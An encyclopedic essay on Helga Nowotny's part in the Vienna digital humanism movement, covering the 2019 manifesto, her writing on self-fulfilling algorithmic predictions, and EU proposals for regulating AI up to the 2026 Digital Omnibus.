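# Helga Nowotny and Digital Humanism as a Program for Governing AI

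## Nowotny and the Vienna Manifesto of 2019

Digital humanism is the view that people should design, use and govern digital technology according to human values and needs. It is also the name of a movement of researchers, centred on Vienna, who try to turn that view into law, research funding and teaching. The movement's founding text is the Digital Humanism Initiative's *Vienna Manifesto on Digital Humanism* (2019), a three-page document with eleven principles and thirty-two authors. Helga Nowotny, a sociologist of science and former president of the European Research Council, co-wrote it.

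The term is older than the manifesto. In *Principles of digital humanism* (2024), Erich Prem, a philosopher at the University of Vienna who takes part in the movement, traces it to Milad Doueihi's French phrase *humanisme numérique* of 2011 and adds that the field still has no universally accepted definition. A more direct model was *Digitaler Humanismus*, a 2018 book by the philosopher Julian Nida-Rümelin and Nathalie Weidenfeld. Hannes Werthner, then dean of informatics at TU Wien, Vienna's technical university, adopted the phrase and translated it into English. The manifesto calls for a digital humanism that "describes, analyzes, and, most importantly, influences" the interplay of technology and humankind. Because it aims to influence that interplay, digital humanism is a political programme as well as a field of study.

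Debates about digital humanism often use two related terms. A human-centred approach means designing and using AI so that human needs, judgement and accountability come first. Alignment with human values means making AI systems act according to what people value. Digital humanism overlaps with both but is broader, because many of its demands concern companies, parliaments and universities, and would still apply even if every AI system did exactly what its users wanted.

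### A career in research policy

Nowotny studied law at the University of Vienna and then sociology at Columbia University in New York. She became professor of science and technology studies at ETH Zurich, where she is now emerita. Scholars in that field study who funds science and technology, which institutions house them, and how the public receives them. Her books deal with social time, uncertainty and innovation. With *In AI We Trust* (2021), she turned to predictive algorithms, which extrapolate from past data to estimate what will happen.

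Alongside her scholarship, Nowotny advised and ran research bodies. According to the *Short CV* on Helga Nowotny's website, she chaired the European Commission's research advisory board from 2001 to 2005. She then helped to found the European Research Council, which funds basic research across the EU solely on scientific excellence. She became its vice-president in 2007 and was president from March 2010 to December 2013. In Austria she chaired the ERA Council Forum, which advised the science ministry on European research policy, and the manifesto lists this post beside her name. According to her website, she now sits on the Austrian Council for Sciences, Technology, and Innovation. She also chairs the science advisory board of the Complexity Science Hub in Vienna, an institute that studies complex systems, whose many interacting parts produce behaviour that cannot be inferred from the parts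 alone.

Computer scientists lead the movement she joined. They are the first six names on the manifesto, and Nowotny, seventh, is the first author from another discipline. They are also the largest group among the thirty-eight people on the Digital Humanism Initiative's *Committee* page, where Nowotny is one of a minority of philosophers, lawyers and social scientists. People who build systems may well look first for a remedy in the system's design, while someone who has spent decades on research policy is more likely to ask who funds the work, what academics are rewarded for and who gets a say in the agenda.

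She had also long been interested in how disciplines work together. *The New Production of Knowledge* (1994), which she co-wrote, describes "Mode 2" research, which teams organise around a practical problem instead of a discipline. She was therefore already familiar with the idea behind a call for computer scientists to work with sociologists and lawyers.

### From workshop to text

Werthner convened the workshop that produced the manifesto. More than a hundred people from universities, government, industry and civil society met in Vienna on 4 and 5 April 2019, with support from the Vienna Science and Technology Fund (WWTF) and the city. The twelve speakers listed in the Digital Humanism Initiative's *Program* were a more varied group than the movement's leadership, and included a historian of computing, a political scientist, a professor of internet law and an anthropologist who spoke on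 mobile telephony in Africa. Nowotny opened the second day with a talk, "Imagining Our Digital Future - How Human Will It Be?", and sat on the closing panel about next steps. Werthner and Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, then led a discussion of a possible "Vienna Declaration".

Vardi wrote afterwards in Communications of the ACM, a magazine for computer scientists, that the workshop's goal was to raise questions rather than provide answers. Within weeks, however, the participants were making demands in a manifesto dated May 2019. They discussed a proposed version in the workshop's final session and, according to the Digital Humanism Initiative's *Summary*, finished the text together online.

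Vitt (2019), in *Vienna Workshop on Digital Humanism*, a report for TU Wien, quotes a doubt raised by James Larus, a dean at the Swiss university EPFL: "Pleas for restraint and ethics might have little weight in the commercial race." Larus still co-wrote the manifesto, which partly addresses his concern by relying on law as well as ethics.

### The diagnosis

The Vienna Manifesto on Digital Humanism opens with a remark by Tim Berners-Lee, the inventor of the web, that the "system is failing". It then lists what has gone wrong. A few companies have monopolised the web. Social media orchestrate extremist opinion and behaviour. Filter bubbles and echo chambers, where people mostly meet views they already share, have become "islands of disjoint truths". People have lost privacy, and digital surveillance has spread.

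These were common complaints at the time. Prem points to Shoshana Zuboff's book on surveillance capitalism and an issue of *Wired* that declared the internet broken, dating both to 2018. The Vienna Manifesto is aimed at online platforms and mentions AI by name only once, in a principle about the education of engineers. But it also calls the automation of human cognitive activities revolutionary and says that machines already surpass people at many tasks in speed, precision "and even analytic deduction".

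The Vienna Manifesto on Digital Humanism argues from the premise that digital technologies result from choices, and so incorporate values, economic interests and assumptions about how the world should be. Many of those choices stay hidden in software. If the web is the result of choices, different ones could remake it. This view of technology is close to the founding assumption of Nowotny's discipline.

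The Vienna Manifesto describes a "co-evolution of technology and humankind", in which humans and digital machines change each other over time with no fixed end. This is hard to reconcile with its central demand that people shape technologies "instead of allowing technologies to shape humans", because in a co-evolution the shaping always runs both ways. The manifesto does not address this difficulty. It could avoid it by demanding only that people have a say in how technology changes them, since they cannot stop it from doing so. Nowotny returned to such tensions in a 2022 essay.

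### The eleven principles

The first principle is that digital technologies should promote democracy and inclusion, which will take special efforts against existing inequalities. The second is that privacy and freedom of speech are essential to democracy and belong at the centre of the movement's work. In the PDF version, the second principle adds that social media and online platforms "need to be altered" to protect free expression, the spread of information and privacy. The current web version of the Digital Humanism Initiative's *Vienna Manifesto on Digital Humanism* (2019) lacks that sentence. The omission matters because the sentence is the manifesto's most direct call for changes to companies' existing products.

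The third principle is that lawmakers should establish effective regulations, based on broad public debate, to secure accurate predictions, fairness and equality, accountability, and transparency in software. The manifesto does not rank these goods, which can conflict. For example, a bank might make its credit model more accurate by using data that puts one group at a disadvantage, and a legislature would then have to choose between accuracy and equality. The manifesto's only guidance for that choice is to hold a public debate first.

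The Vienna Manifesto's fourth principle is that regulators need to intervene against technology monopolies, because these concentrate market power and stifle innovation. This is ordinary competition policy, with a competitive market as the solution. The principle's closing sentence goes further, stating that governments should not leave all decisions to markets.

The fifth principle, on decisions by machines, is the most important of the eleven for governing AI. Its first part requires that humans continue to make, and answer for, any decision that could affect individual or collective human rights. Its second part is that automated systems should only support human decisions, never replace them. The first part covers matters such as asylum, bail or welfare benefits, but the second, taken literally, would rule out an automatic spam filter. Prem's paraphrase, that the principle applies whenever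 people are affected, is still very broad. The Vienna Manifesto also gives no test of what counts as a human decision, so an official who approves whatever a program recommends would satisfy the wording.

The sixth, seventh and eighth principles deal with research and universities:

- Computer science must collaborate with the social sciences, the humanities and other disciplines.
- Universities, as the place where people produce new knowledge and cultivate critical thought, have a special responsibility and must be aware of it.
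- Researchers in universities and industry must engage openly with society and reflect on their own methods, while defending the freedom of science.

The one on universities is the weakest of the eleven, since it asks for awareness and for nothing that anyone could check.

Under the ninth principle, practitioners everywhere share responsibility for the effects of information technology and need to understand that no technology is neutral. Under the last two, future engineers need curricula that combine engineering with the humanities and social sciences, and schools should teach informatics together with its social consequences as early as possible.

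Five of the eleven principles concern research or education, and only one each concerns regulation, monopolies and automated decisions. Prem notes the academic undertone. This is to be expected in a text by professors, who have far more influence over curricula than over monopolies.

### Nowotny's share in the text

Nowotny gave a talk, joined the closing panel and put her name to the result. Beyond that the record is thin. The Initiative credits the drafting to the participants as a group and assigns no passage to any one of them. The list of authors is not alphabetical and comes with no explanation of its order, so her seventh place reveals little. (Prem counts thirty-one authors, all of them academic. The list has thirty-two, and two of those work for the WWTF.)

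Co-evolution is the idea in the manifesto most likely to have come from Nowotny, but the attribution is uncertain. Vitt, writing three days after the workshop, quotes her on the "Co-evolution between humans and machines", and the word appears in the manifesto. However, the Initiative's summary presents co-evolution as a theme of the whole workshop, and Edward Lee, the Berkeley computer scientist who is second on the list, published a book called *The Coevolution* a year later. Nowotny also told the workshop that people must prepare for increasing complexity and "learn how to navigate through it". That sounds much more like her other work, but the manifesto touches on it only in a passing reference to a "complex interplay".

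As an author, Nowotny is responsible for the whole manifesto. The public evidence doesn't show which sentences she wrote, so the works she wrote alone are a better source for her views on AI.

### What grew from it

The workshop led to the Digital Humanism Initiative, a standing network that TU Wien runs. The Initiative's *News, Events, and Highlights* records that its lecture series began online in June 2020 with Vardi on the lessons of Covid-19, and the series was still running in November 2026. Nowotny has stayed involved. The Initiative's *Program* for its March 2022 workshop lists her in a session on interdisciplinarity, and a year later she and George Metakides presented the Initiative's statement on ChatGPT.

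The movement's first book, *Perspectives on Digital Humanism*, collects 46 essays from computer science, law and the humanities, according to the Digital Humanism Initiative. They include Nowotny's essay on the tensions of digital humanism. The book came out online in late 2021, with a publication date of 2022. A textbook followed in 2023 and had reached a million downloads by March 2026.

TU Wien Informatics' *Digital Humanism* overview also lists a UNESCO chair, held by Peter Knees and Julia Neidhardt since 2023, and a doctoral college from 2024. The fellowship programme that the Digital Humanism Initiative runs with Vienna's Institute for Human Sciences has brought researchers to the city since 2022. In October 2026, the Initiative reported a record 497 applications for summer 2027.

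Local public money paid for much of this growth. The WWTF made its first large call for research projects on digital humanism in 2020 and a second in 2023, according to its *Digital Humanism* page. WWTF's *Information and Communication Technology 2026* (2026) sets out a third, worth €5 million. Michael Stampfer, the fund's managing director, co-wrote the manifesto. This connection helps explain why institutions formed so quickly around a three-page text, but it also makes the funding weak evidence of outside approval.

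Signatures have come more slowly. The manifesto had more than a thousand by the start of 2024, and the Digital Humanism Initiative's *Supporters* page showed 1,269 in September 2026. Ten of the fifteen supporting institutions listed there are Austrian, including TU Wien, its informatics faculty and its library, which are counted separately. That is a modest and rather local following for a call to politicians and industry leaders "all around the globe".

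The idea has gone further in Austrian politics. Prem records that it entered the coalition agreement of 2020, and that the foreign ministers of Austria, the Czech Republic and Slovakia signed a declaration on digital humanism in 2021. In the summer of 2026 four Vienna universities set up a joint company, the Center for Digital Humanism Vienna, with Knees as designated director. WU Vienna's *Center for Digital Humanism Vienna founded* (2026) explains that researchers stay at their own universities while the centre coordinates. The city and the federal science ministry back the centre, whose tasks include giving expert advice to politicians and public administration. In the city's announcement, APA-OTS's *Neues Center for Digital Humanism Vienna stärkt Wien als internationale Hauptstadt* (2026), the councillor for culture and science, Veronica Kaup-Hasler, insists that digitalisation must not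 be left to the free market, a stronger demand than the 2019 manifesto's, which was only that governments not leave *all* decisions to the market.

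## The 2022 essay on human values and the tensions with AI

The manifesto left open how people can shape a technology that is also shaping them. Nowotny addressed this problem in her short essay for *Perspectives on Digital Humanism*. Writing alone, she is more doubtful than readers might expect from a co-author of the manifesto. She says digital humanism assumes that a human-centred approach to AI is possible, and that this entails alignment with human values. She keeps this assumption but spends most of the essay on the tensions that make such an approach difficult.

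### From co-evolution to complexity

Nowotny starts from the idea that humans are co-evolving with the machines they have made. Masses of data, efficient algorithms and huge computing power have brought this about, and nobody can predict whether it will lead to a dead end or to new forms of life. People distrust these machines but still rely on them, for example by handing over their data despite worrying about surveillance. In line with the manifesto, she insists that human judgement should override automated responses in critical situations and that someone must be accountable when things go wrong.

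She then says that people take heart from believing they have a slight advantage over the machines and that human ingenuity will win, but warns that this belief may turn out to be an illusion. It is also one of the premises of digital humanism, since anyone who hopes to build human values into technology is counting on people to stay ahead of it.

Her doubts are based on history. Humans have always tried to control their tools, and their confidence peaked in the modern age. According to *Helga Nowotny*, a page about her from Vienna's Institute for Human Sciences (IWM), the modern story of progress rested on the "hubris of total control". Nowotny dates the turning point to the mid-twentieth century, when the makers of the atomic bomb left behind radioactive waste that nobody could control. After the war, population and output grew so fast that environmental damage became noticeable worldwide.

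Nowotny concludes that digital humanism must give up linear thinking and learn to deal with complex systems. As she explains in *In AI We Trust* (2021), changes in the output of a non-linear system are not proportional to changes in its input. A tiny difference at the start can become a large one later, and the system can pass a tipping point and change its state.

Of her two historical examples, environmental damage, with its tipping points, supports this argument better than radioactive waste does. Physicists can calculate the decay of the waste thousands of years ahead, so the failure there was political. Governments made the waste before they had anywhere to put it. Some attempts at control also succeed, as when governments phased out most of the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer. The history supports a more modest claim, that people rarely foresee everything a technology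 will do and should leave themselves room to correct it. Nowotny's practical advice, that digital humanists should have the courage to experiment, is close to this.

### Unequal interests and unsettled identities

The most visible tensions in the essay are old conflicts of economic, political and social interest that digital technology makes worse. The Covid-19 pandemic exposed inequalities, false news reduced science to opinion, and workers feared that automation would destroy jobs faster than it created them. In her 2021 book, Nowotny argues from her own discipline that rapid technical change deepens existing inequalities because societies adopt technologies selectively and never share the benefits equally.

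She therefore rejects a digital humanism that only cultivates educated, digitally skilled individuals, and argues that it must enter the political contest over how people live together. Aligning AI with human values is complicated because people's values and interests conflict. A system that serves a lender's aims perfectly may ruin the borrower. Nowotny calls for new modes of digital governance, but she names no institution, power or procedure for deciding between the two. The digital humanism movement made concrete proposals only later, after the release of ChatGPT.

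Other tensions concern identity. For Nowotny, the core question of digital humanism is what makes us human and how dealing with digital machines changes us. Some people feel that an algorithm knows them better than they know themselves. She also thinks information overload and emotional overextension are now the typical experience of the digital age, as acceleration was of the modern age.

The point about overload grows out of Nowotny's work on time. In a 1989 book she described an "extended present", in which new technologies bring into everyday life options that once belonged to a distant future. She told the sociologist Elena Esposito, in *Helga Nowotny in Conversation with Elena Esposito* (2022), that digital technology has taken this further and that people now live in "a kind of digital time machine". The point about overload is the least developed part of the essay. Nowotny offers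 no evidence that overload is the typical experience, and her remedy, new spaces that reconcile physical presence with virtual life, is vague. But in her 2021 book she links identity to prediction, suggesting that people may trust a predictive algorithm because it addresses them personally, while they distrust the system behind it as impersonal.

### Predictions that come true because people act on them

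In *On our power to fulfil the prophecies of predictive algorithms*, Nowotny acknowledges that institutions have sensible reasons to use these algorithms. They may lower costs and produce more consistent decisions than human judges, whose verdicts on similar cases vary. Problems arise when people forget that the output is only a probability. Because the forecast is about them as individuals and comes from mathematics that even experts may be unable to inspect, they believe the algorithm knows the future and begin to adapt to its predictions.

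The result is a self-fulfilling prediction, a forecast that comes true because people act on it. The sociologist Robert Merton, who taught Nowotny at Columbia, named the idea in 1948. She told Esposito that the scale on which it can now operate is new. She sees a paradox in people using AI to gain control over an uncertain future, because AI also has "the power … to make us act in the ways it predicts", which reduces their control.

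Nowotny's larger worry is that people will slide back into determinism. For most of history they believed that gods or fate had fixed their future, and she counts the idea of an open future, which people can partly shape, among humanity's greatest social inventions. Noreen Herzfeld, in a review of *In AI We Trust*, sums up the danger as a future that the past largely determines. Esposito, who has compared algorithms to divination, replied in the interview that trust in prediction and belief in an open future are incompatible and that people need both.

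Suppose, for example, that 1,000 people each borrow the same sum. At 5% interest, 100 of them (10%) would default. A scoring program wrongly puts their risk at 20%, so the lender charges 15% interest instead. The higher payments push another 100 borrowers into default, which brings the default rate to the predicted 20%. An auditor who compares the predictions with the outcomes will find no error, and a new version of the program trained on this record will also predict 20%.

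Now suppose the program had put the risk at 10%, so the lender had charged 5%. Only 100 people would have defaulted, and that score would also have matched the record. Let *r(s)* be the interest rate the lender charges after seeing a score *s*, and let *p(r)* be the share of borrowers who default at rate *r*. The score looks accurate whenever *p(r(s)) = s*. Here *p*(5%) is 10% and *p*(15%) is 20%, so both scores pass. The audit can't show that charging 15% caused half of the 200 defaults.

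A held-out group would reveal it. The lender picks 200 of the 1,000 borrowers at random and charges them 5% interest, whatever the program predicts. About 20 of them (10%) default, compared with about 160 (20%) of the other 800, who pay 15% interest. Because the lender chose at random, the groups should differ in little except the interest rate, so the rate explains the gap. Chance might move the 20 defaults up or down by about eight, but it would hardly ever produce the 40 that the score implies. Lenders have a reason to avoid this test, since it means giving cheap loans to people they consider bad risks.

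In this example, only the lender has to believe the score; the borrowers don't even have to know it exists. Nowotny, however, writes mostly about an illusion among the people the algorithm assesses, as if they could regain their agency by remembering that it only estimates. A borrower who remembered this would still have to pay 15%. Credit scoring is also a realistic case. In *What is digital humanism?*, Carrigan quotes Julian Nida-Rümelin and Dorothea Winter, who list it among the tasks for which people are handing responsibility to AI.

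The paradox also has limits. A protein doesn't fold differently because a program has predicted its shape. Forecasts don't always change behaviour either. Nowotny's own book notes that scientists had long predicted a pandemic, yet governments were still unprepared. Prediction undermines control only where someone acts on the forecast and the action changes the outcome. This claim is narrower than hers, but people can often test it.

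### Why principles are not enough

Nowotny writes that appeals to ethical principles are important but need the support of widely shared attitudes and practices, which should draw on a humanistic ideal of living together. She gives one reason in her 2021 book, where she recalls that at conferences on "beneficial AI" she often found it hard to tell sincere concern from corporate attempts to claim "ethics ownership".

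The loan example suggests another reason, which applies even to honest companies. A lender might sincerely endorse fairness and accuracy, pass every audit it knows of, and still cause half of its borrowers' defaults. To find out, it would need to routinely assign borrowers to different loan prices at random and compare how often each group defaults. It would also need staff with the authority to change the price afterwards. Nowotny's argument implies a need for this sort of practice, although her essay contains no such example. Serrano, Striano and Umbrello (2024), in *Digital humanism as a bottom-up ethics*, also look beyond general principles, to dialogue among everyone with a stake in a technology.

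Even a perfect test would leave some questions open, such as whether a lender should charge poorer people more if they do default more often. Some will see this as a question of sound pricing and others as one of justice, and no measurement can settle which it is. Nowotny uses the term "wicked problems" for cases like this, where people disagree about what the problem is and no final solution exists. She wants digital humanism to address them anyway, without expecting a technical fix.

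She also asks for sensitivity to the different social settings in which people use digital technology. In 2021 she judged that neither predictive algorithms nor their training data were sensitive enough to context. Her judgment was fair for the scoring programs of the time, which typically worked from a fixed list of facts about each person, but it no longer describes the best AI. A current language model can read a borrower's letter about a missed payment alongside the contract and the relevant law, and can ask about anything missing.

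However, better reading doesn't remove the self-fulfilling prediction. If a lender's files contain only loans at 15%, they provide no direct evidence of what would happen at 5%. A capable model might identify this gap and even design the held-out test, but the lender would still have to agree to run it.

### Who controls a co-evolution?

Edward Lee, who co-wrote the manifesto, takes co-evolution further than Nowotny. He rejects what he calls "digital creationism", the belief that technology results from deliberate design. Lee compares software engineers to sources of mutation because they produce variants, while users, markets and existing tools determine which ones spread. He borrows an image from the French philosopher Alain, who said that the sea fashions the fishing boats of Brittany because it sinks the bad ones and people copy the rest.

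If Lee is right, ethical engineers can't guarantee good outcomes. He also doubts two remedies in the manifesto he signed. Breaking up monopolies might speed up the mutations, and keeping a human in charge of a decision achieves little if a machine already steers that person's choices. He thinks societies can at best nudge the process through incentives, penalties and public education.

Prem considers Lee's view compatible with digital humanism. He points out that farmers don't fully control nature either, but they still cultivate land and breed animals. Nowotny similarly accepts that control is limited but still wants regulation. In *AI as an Agent of Change*, her slides for a 2023 conference, she writes that technologies "shape societies and are shaped by them", and she follows the question of who controls agency with "the necessity of regulation".

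She could also use Lee's image against him, although this reply is a reconstruction. Parliaments can change the conditions that decide which digital products survive, though they have no such power over the sea. If a law made lenders pay for the defaults that their prices cause, self-confirming scores would become less profitable and fewer lenders would copy them. Lee allows for incentives and penalties of this kind, so he and Nowotny differ mainly in how much they expect from them.

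### What is human about a human-centred approach?

If humans change along with their machines, it is unclear which humans a human-centred approach should put at the centre. Nida-Rümelin's *What is digital humanism* gives a firmer answer than Nowotny does. He argues that humans can deliberate, meaning they can weigh reasons and let them guide their judgements, actions and feelings. This gives them authorship of their own lives and makes them responsible for what they do. He warns against a kind of animism that treats ChatGPT as if it understood and advised its users. He also warns against the opposite mistake of seeing humans as digital machines, which would leave no room for open deliberation or responsibility.

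Nowotny partly agrees. She writes that people lose agency when they forget that humans created the technologies they credit with it, which is close to what Nida-Rümelin calls animism. But she doesn't define the human by a single capacity. She could reply, consistently with her views, that authorship depends on circumstances as well as reason, though she has not said this herself. The borrower who pays 15% can deliberate as well as anyone and still default because of someone else's forecast. Nida-Rümelin explains why that outcome wrongs a responsible person, and Nowotny's account of prediction helps explain how it happens.

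Prem sees a problem with giving humans a special place, because computer science offers a model of practically everything, including living beings, and so implies that humans and machines are equivalent. Digital humanists want to build on that science and still keep humans and machines apart, which Prem calls an "inherent paradox". He has no sympathy for post-humanism that expects a super-AI to make humans obsolete. But he classes digital humanism as "critical post-humanism" because it has absorbed the standard objections that the older humanism took the European white man as its model, overrated the individual and ignored nature. He also finds that it offers too few technological alternatives and too little guidance that engineers could apply directly.

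Nowotny partly answers the paradox in her essay. She grants that there is little agreement on what life or consciousness is, but observes that people and machines keep interacting in messy ways regardless. Digital humanism can therefore work on the tensions without first settling the boundary. Her position on nature is strong because she treats digitalisation and the environmental crisis as a single problem. Her position on Europe is more open to criticism because she presents digital humanism as heir to a European heritage, though she is aware of the danger and reminded Esposito that countries around the world once had to adapt to Western clock time. She has no comparable answer to the complaint about missing guidance.

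In *Are we done with (Wordy) manifestos?*, the philosopher Giacomo Pezzano (2024) quotes Nowotny's question about what makes us human and how digital machines change us, and argues that most digital humanists don't take it seriously enough. He calls them "extroverted" because they ask how to humanise technology, whereas an "introverted" digital humanist would ask how technology remakes human reason. He argues that Renaissance humanism depended on the printed book, so digital media may produce a different humanism with other ways of thinking. A written manifesto leaves out this possibility because it presupposes that public reasoning happens in text. Pezzano suggests a playable manifesto instead, and thinks Machiavelli would now do better to make *The Prince* as a video game.

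The charge of extroversion fits the manifesto better than it fits Nowotny, who asks both of his questions in her essay. She also answers the idea that media will produce a new kind of human, arguing that digital humanism can help people discover who they are "without determining what we will be". The following reply to his case against text is again a reconstruction. A game could teach people how a self-fulfilling prediction works, perhaps better than an essay could, by letting them play the borrower. But a real borrower who wants to challenge a lender needs a contract, a law and a written decision to appeal against.

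Olivia Guest, a cognitive scientist at Radboud University, criticises the term "human-centred" itself. *What Does 'Human-Centred AI' Mean?* (Guest, 2026) defines AI as any relationship in which an artefact appears to do some human cognitive work. By that definition, even an abacus can count as AI. Calling a system human-centred also doesn't distinguish good AI from bad, because all AI already centres on humans. It depends on users, programmers and often badly paid workers whom the public never sees.

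Guest proposes to ask what happens to people's skills, and distinguishes three kinds of relationship:

- **Enhancement** is beneficial. People who learn the abacus gain a skill and get better at mental arithmetic.
- **Replacement** is neutral. A calculator does sums for adults who can already do them.
- **Displacement** is harmful. A calculator in the hands of a child who can't yet add keeps the child from learning.

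Guest classes language models that write essays, image generators and companion chatbots all as displacement. Her own calculator example counts against such a sweeping verdict, because in it the same device harms one user and not another. In her 2025 preprint of the article, she also rates these systems' output as worse than human work. That is no longer true of current models for many kinds of writing, but her concern about skills doesn't depend on it, because a student who hands in a flawless machine-written essay still hasn't practised writing one.

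Guest holds that human-aligned values exist only in systems where people actively uphold them, and that people must keep negotiating them. This is close to Nowotny's view that principles need shared practices. Nowotny could therefore drop the claim that people can build values into a machine once and for all, and still demand a human-centred approach from the people who own and use the machine. This reply is also a reconstruction, and it would commit her to saying who must uphold the values and what happens if they don't.

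## ChatGPT and the proposals for regulation, 2023 to 2026

Digital humanists became more specific about who should uphold human values in technology after the American company OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. ChatGPT is a form of generative AI, which produces text, images or code. The Digital Humanism Initiative (2023) published a statement on it in March, which Nowotny presented on 28 March in an online lecture with George Metakides, president of the Digital Enlightenment Forum.

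Both texts are shared work. The Initiative wrote the statement in the first person plural and announced the lecture as a presentation of it (Digital Humanism Initiative, 2023). The slides, *ChatGPT and a possible new online world* (Nowotny and Metakides, 2023), don't show who contributed what. But soon afterwards Nowotny repeated parts of the argument almost word for word in her own foreword to *Die KI sei mit euch*, the German edition of *In AI We Trust*, so she clearly accepts its core.

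### From training costs to political power

The Initiative first argues that only a few companies and governments can afford the computing power and data needed to train a very large model. "Nobody can build such tools in a garage", it writes, and universities are falling behind too. Start-ups with generous backers may keep up for a while, until a larger company buys them. In this winner-takes-all market, a handful of companies decide where AI research goes next.

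The Initiative argued that these companies then gain political power by lobbying and by owning platforms that can nudge, herd and polarise public opinion. Misleading material fills the public sphere, where citizens deliberate, and people lose a shared sense of what is true. The Initiative also objected that the companies were running a huge field experiment on everyone without their consent.

The point about cost is now only partly true. Companies such as China's DeepSeek let anyone download their models, so a university can run and adapt a strong model that it could not afford to train. In February 2025 the Digital Humanism Initiative held a lecture on whether DeepSeek meant the "democratization of AI" or was media hype. It was probably a bit of both. Researchers can study a downloaded model, but the company chose what to train and can decide not to publish the next one.

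The Initiative defends its claim that economic power turns into political power only by saying that history offers enough examples. Nowotny gives the claim some support in *AI as an Agent of Change*, a report she wrote later in 2023 for the Royal Flemish Academy of Belgium. She cites the economic historian Carlota Perez, who found that each major technological shift quickly concentrated wealth in a few hands, until governments had to step in. But this history also suggests that great private wealth did not stop governments from acting.

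The weakest step in the argument is the one from concentration to a damaged public sphere. The Initiative's list of abuses includes scam emails, fake news and malware, which anyone with a decent model can produce. Breaking up OpenAI wouldn't stop these abuses, and wider access to AI would also help scammers.

### Aims, means and a gap

In their slides, Nowotny and Metakides sorted the proposals into aims and means. They wanted a varied research landscape in which universities as well as companies can develop AI tools that serve human needs. They also wanted to prevent another winner-takes-all market. They called it a priority to make AI a public good under democratic government.

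As means they listed five EU laws, antitrust action and a precautionary principle for AI. They also asked for rules that lawmakers keep updating. The slides give only the names of the laws, which work roughly as follows:

| Law | What it does | Aim it serves |
|---|---|---|
| General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) | Organisations need a legal ground to use personal data, and people can ask to see, correct or delete it. | Democratic government, indirectly, by limiting surveillance |
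| Digital Markets Act (DMA) | The largest platforms must not favour their own services and must open some of them to competitors. | No new winner-takes-all market |
| Digital Services Act (DSA) | Platforms must deal with reports of illegal content, and the largest must also reduce risks to elections and public debate. | Democratic government, by protecting the public sphere |
| Data Act | Users of connected devices can obtain and share the data these produce, and customers can change cloud providers more easily. | No new winner-takes-all market |
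| AI Act | The EU bans some uses of AI and imposes duties on those who make or use high-risk systems. | AI as a public good, in so far as elected legislators set its limits |

WhatsApp has opened its messaging to other companies' apps to comply with the DMA, according to Digital Watch's *New EU rules aim to accelerate GDPR complaint handling*. Antitrust suits, such as those the US government brought against Google, have the same aim as the DMA.

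None of these laws secures varied research. A university could use every right in the table and still lack the computing power to train a large model. In her Flemish report, Nowotny puts the private share of investment in AI research and development at 90% in both the US and the EU. The gap also affects safety because, as Nowotny points out in the German foreword, no university has the computing power or the data to check the safety measures that companies announce.

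Closing that gap takes public money more than regulation. The EU now provides some through its AI Factories, which offer researchers and start-ups time on supercomputers. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview lists them as a separate measure alongside the law. In the Weizenbaum-Institut's *KI-Innovation beruht auf Commons, nicht Big Tech*, Sebastian Koth favours decentralised AI infrastructure that serves the common good.

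The laws also fall short of making AI a public good. Economists use the term for things that nobody can keep others from using and that don't run out, such as street lighting. The Initiative uses it in a more political sense, to mean that everyone should benefit from AI and the public should set its direction. A free chatbot gives people access but no say in how AI develops. Under the AI Act, legislators can forbid a use or attach conditions to it, but they can't decide what companies build.

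Public control of AI has its own dangers, because handing AI to a state that its citizens can't hold to account would only move the concentration of power from companies to government. IWM's *Digital Humanism Summit on AI and Democratic Sustainability* records that when the Initiative and its partners held a follow-up summit in July 2023, the organisers worried about AI in the hands of "government bureaucracies" as well as Big Tech.

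The slides mention the precautionary principle in one line. The principle lets regulators act against a serious and plausible danger before anyone has proved harm, but its effect depends on how strictly they apply it. Nowotny's foreword suggests a fairly strict version. She complains that companies could release these models without any approval procedure, and she recalls the safety rules that societies developed for medicines and aircraft. The AI Act only partly follows this approach. Makers of high-risk systems must show that the systems meet the requirements before selling them, but a company needs no permission to release a new general-purpose model.

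### Nowotny's own emphasis

At "Can Machines Save the World?", a conference in Vienna in November 2023, Nowotny described making AI a public good as a "long road ahead" and asked where the voices of citizens were. Her slides are little more than headings, but her Flemish report of the same title gives the details. She writes that governments must regulate AI and citizens must take part. Existing institutions date from a time with different problems, so she wants a new institutional framework and thinks digital humanism has little chance without one. In her most concrete example, a public health system that gives a technology company access to data in return for AI services may end up depending on that company for years on unfair terms.

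Yet she and the academy's steering committee agreed on three recommendations, none of which is a regulation. One is for a public campaign, "AI for citizens – citizens for AI", with money for an initial three years. Another is for basic AI research on the model of the European Research Council, where scientists choose their own topics. The last is for research on AI's social effects in areas that large companies are likely to neglect. These recommendations address the aim that the five laws miss. They also reflect her career in research policy and may be her most distinctive contribution in 2023. She also mentions that universities lack computing power, but doesn't say how much they need or who should run it.

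She is less confident about legislation. In the German foreword she compares law and technology to Achilles and the tortoise in Zeno's paradox, in which Achilles never quite catches up. She welcomes what Europe and the US are doing but doubts that it will give people the control over AI that they expect over other technologies. She writes that AI may need entirely new institutions and a new kind of legislation that keeps pace with experience, but she leaves the design of both to others.

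In February 2024 Nowotny lectured near Cape Town on the illusion of control, a theme from her work on prediction, and on "wisdom and the regulation of AI". *The illusion of control Wisdom and regulation of AI* (2024), an account by the host institute, AIMS South Africa, is mostly about education. Nowotny said that people should trust children to use common sense and wisdom while technology helps to teach them, and the panel hoped that AI would give every child a personal tutor. Wisdom does not help a borrower who never learns that a program has scored them and who needs a legal right to be told, though it may well help with uses of AI that no legislature has foreseen.

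### From the AI Act to the Digital Omnibus

The AI Act was still a draft when Nowotny and Metakides gave their lecture. The European Commission had proposed it in 2021, before ChatGPT's release, and legislators later added a chapter on general-purpose models. The EU published the final law in July 2024, as the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) timeline shows. The first bans took effect in February 2025, and the rules for general-purpose models followed in August.

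The duties for high-risk systems, such as programs that score exams, sort job applications or rate borrowers, were to follow in August 2026. But in November 2025 the Commission proposed the "Digital Omnibus on AI", a law that amends the Act. Parliament approved it on 16 June 2026 by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to Agence Europe's *European Parliament gives final green light to simplification of EU rules*. The member states' governments approved it on 29 June. The EU published the law on 24 July, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), nine days before the duties would have begun.

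Stand-alone high-risk systems now have until 2 December 2027 to comply, and AI inside regulated products has until 2 August 2028, according to the Council of the EU's *Artificial Intelligence* announcement. One reason for the delay is that technical standards were missing. A company that follows the official standards can presume it complies with the law, but the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published only one standard, on quality management.

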